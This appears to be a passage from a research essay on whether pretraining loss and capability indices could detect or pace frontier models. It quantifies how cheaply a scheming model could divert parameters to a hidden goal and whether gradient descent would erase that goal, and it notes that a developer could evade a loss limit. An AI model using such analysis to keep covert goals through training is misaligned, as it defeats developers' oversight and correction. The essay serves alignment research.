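The record accompanied a reply to Pachocki, who had proposed that developers agree on limits to pretraining loss until they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data but objected that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was the first author of the 2020 scaling laws and helped make loss the field's standard measure.

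### From loss to capability

Better prediction is useful to developers because it tends to come with greater ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a common measure of ability, combines many benchmark results into one score. With enough models, a regression could estimate how many points the index rises for each nat that loss falls.

In November 2026 Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, fitted such a regression to 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights. Their sizes ranged from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and their developers had released them between January 2025 and July 2026. The regression has the form

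index = a + b × loss of the base model + c × release date

Ivanov normalised the loss so that the choice of tokeniser doesn't matter. The formula explains 90% of the variation in the index. At a fixed loss, the index rises by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. This is about 52% of the rate for the best open-weight models, which improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. Measuring the loss on web text, code or a mixture made little difference.

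Converting a diversion into index points would require b, the change in the index per nat of loss, but Ivanov gives only c. The difference between 13.3 and 6.9 points a year suggests that lower loss accounts for about half of the progress. Dividing that difference by OpenAI's annual fall in loss wouldn't give b, because OpenAI's models and test text are different.

Two of OpenAI's models allow a cruder estimate. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports losses and scores that Kaplan gave for them, using Anthropic's internal version of the index. GPT-4o has a loss of about 0.903 and scores 127, while GPT-4.5 has a loss of 0.876 and scores 137. Neither is a reasoning model, so the comparison leaves out the largest effects of reinforcement learning:

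(137 − 127)/(0.903 − 0.876) ≈ 370 points per nat

At that rate, diverting 1% of a model's 405 billion parameters lowers its score by about 0.06 points, and diverting half lowers it by 4.5. The data accompanying Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* give GPT-5.2 a confidence interval of 149 to 157, so an effect of 0.06 points is far too small to detect with the index.

The rate of 370 points per nat is more likely too high than too low, because GPT-4.5 came out later than GPT-4o and some of its advantage probably came from other improvements. The rate is also based on only two models, and the losses are again for code.

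A small average increase in loss can also come from a large increase on a few tokens. An increase of 0.000155 nats per token might mean that every prediction gets slightly worse, or that one prediction in ten thousand gets worse by 1.55 nats, which cuts the probability of the right token to about a fifth of what it was. In Huang and colleagues' linear network, a shortage of capacity removes the least useful features first, and those may serve rare tasks. If large language models behave the same way, diverting parameters would remove some of the model's specialised knowledge and leave its common abilities almost unchanged. The model's score on a benchmark that tests that knowledge would fall much more than the average loss suggests.

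Loss can also rise without any fall in ability. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to text that contains the letter, yet it could be arbitrarily capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) use the same example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* to show how a developer could evade a limit on loss, and they expect that subtler methods exist.

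### Loss and reward

Reinforcement learning weakens the connection further. After pretraining, developers have the model attempt tasks and adjust its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The model's abilities can improve a great deal while the loss of its base model stays the same. Faisal gives these figures from Kaplan's article:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
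| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose by 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, with almost no change in loss. At 370 points per nat, pretraining alone would have had to lower the loss by about 0.06 nats to produce the same gain. That is more than the whole size term for Llama 3.1 405B under the Chinchilla formula, so even unlimited parameters would not have reduced that model's loss by as much. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

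The trend over time supports this. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, which implies that most of the progress in between came after pretraining. Epoch AI found that its index began to rise faster around when reasoning models appeared. The blogger nostalgebraist adds in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that progress sped up once at each company by about a factor of two, at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning explains both speed-ups.

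For Carlsmith's argument, this means that a loss cost isn't a reward cost. During reinforcement learning, the parameters that a schemer saves or spends matter through their effect on reward. If R(N) is the reward that a model with N parameters reaches by the end of that stage, the quantity to estimate is

R(N) − R((1−f)N)

and the scaling laws for pretraining loss don't contain R. Someone would have to fit R to reinforcement learning runs at several model sizes. The result would also depend on the tasks, since a model that already earns full marks on a task gains nothing there from more capacity.

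Reward could fall by more than the small difference in loss suggests, because it often depends on a long answer being right as a whole. If the loss were 0.000155 nats higher on every token of a particular 1,000-token solution, the model would be about 14% less likely to produce that exact text. The real effect should usually be smaller, because most problems have many acceptable solutions and reinforcement learning can directly raise the probability of a good one, whatever that probability was after pretraining.

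Skills that pretraining loss doesn't measure also affect reward. According to Techkoll, METR's researchers have suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example when reasoning at length. That would explain why OpenAI's loss curve bends in 2026 while capability indices show no break. Diverting some of a model's parameters would barely affect reward if this skill takes up few of them, but could reduce reward by more than the pretraining laws predict if it needs a lot of capacity. Larsen and colleagues consider it unclear to what extent further post-training depends on better pretrained models, but find it plausible that existing ones are already good enough for post-training to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

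Reward may also be a noisier signal than loss. In the 1.3-billion-parameter experiments in *Physics of Language Models*, benchmark accuracy varied greatly between seeds, even when every model read the text in the same order. A developer comparing finished models by their scores would then find a small reduction in available capacity even harder to detect than one comparing losses.

### Could so small a cost steer training?

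Converting parameters into training tokens helps to judge the pressure on a hidden goal. In a compute-optimal model, adding a small share to the parameters lowers the loss as much as adding the same share to the training tokens. Carlsmith's million parameters are a millionth of a trillion-parameter model, which is compute-optimal at about 16 trillion tokens, so saving them is worth 16 million tokens. If the developer uses 16 million tokens for each update of the weights, that is one extra update at the end of training. The 50 parameters of a pointer to a concept are worth 800 tokens, or little more than a page of text.

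A difference this small is about what a single training update achieves late in such a run, when an average update lowers the loss by around 10^−8 nats. Differences of this size arguably do steer training, because gradient descent adjusts each weight in whatever direction lowers the loss at that moment, however small the slope. It doesn't wait to compare finished models and discard the worse one.

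A slope can be small and still prevail over noise if it keeps pointing the same way. Suppose that each update moves a weight by the learning rate η times an average slope g, plus random variation of size σ from the choice of text in that batch. After T updates, the two contributions are roughly

systematic movement = ηgT

random movement = ησ√T

The systematic part of a weight's movement exceeds the random part once the number of updates, T, exceeds (σ/g)², where g is the slope and σ is the size of the random variation in the gradient. Over a million updates, the two parts are equal if the slope is a thousandth as large as the random variation. Adam, the most common training algorithm, also divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so a weak but steady slope can move a weight about as fast as a strong one.

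This calculation assumes that g stays constant. In a real network, the best use of a weight changes as the other weights change, so a slope may change direction within a million updates. The learning rate also falls towards the end of a run, which limits how far a slope that appears late can move a weight. A slope much smaller than a thousandth of the noise would have little effect before training stopped.

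The scaling law estimates how much the loss would fall if the network replaced a whole mechanism and put all the diverted parameters to good use, but gradient descent responds only to the effect of small changes to the current weights. If a function does not help reduce the loss, the gradient does not preserve it, and any change to its weights that lowers the loss can gradually overwrite it, as in Huang and colleagues' linear network.

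In Carlsmith's account, by contrast, a schemer's goal is the reason the model performs well in training. Weakening the goal slightly could make performance worse immediately, while the freed parameters would help only after another motive had replaced it. Training could therefore leave the goal in place even though a model without it would have a lower loss.

The opposing argument is that loss differences smaller than the noise between seeds don't determine which complete model training produces. Changing the seed alone moves the final loss of small models by several thousandths of a nat, and training doesn't select among seeds. If chance events early in training lead one run towards a schemer and another towards an honest model, a difference of 10^−8 nats between their final losses can't be the cause. Carlsmith also allows that noise could swamp such small advantages.

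Fehlauer and colleagues give this argument some support. Their models agreed quickly and reliably on frequent tokens and function words such as "the", but much less on rare tokens and words with specific content. The text evidently leaves some parts of a model's behaviour more open to chance than others, and a hidden goal that affects only rare situations would plausibly be among them. However, the larger models in the study grew more alike late in training, so chance may matter less at the frontier.

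A developer choosing among finished models sees only their losses, so it makes sense to compare a small difference in loss with the noise between seeds. By that standard, even a 1% diversion would almost never affect the choice. The same comparison is wrong for pressure within a single run. A run with an unlucky seed may end 0.005 nats higher than another, but its gradient still pushes towards a lower loss at every step. Variation between batches and too few updates can keep a small slope from having an effect, but neither can be measured from the final losses of different runs.

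The case for steering is therefore strongest when many parameters are diverted to machinery that contributes nothing to performance. If the machinery takes 1% of Llama, removing it would lower the loss by as much as training on about 214 billion more tokens, or more than 13,000 updates of 16 million tokens each. Gradient descent could achieve this substantial gain, provided that a gradual path leads to it. Saving a million parameters would lower the loss by only as much as a single update, and the order in which a model happens to acquire its goals is likely to matter more.

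Experiments on small models could test this directly. Diverting 1% of the parameters raises the loss by about 14 times as many nats in a model with 191 million parameters as in one with 405 billion. Researchers could train a function that doesn't improve prediction into a small model, continue ordinary pretraining, and measure how quickly the function fades. Repeating the test with a function that the model relies on to perform well would show whether that reliance keeps it from fading.
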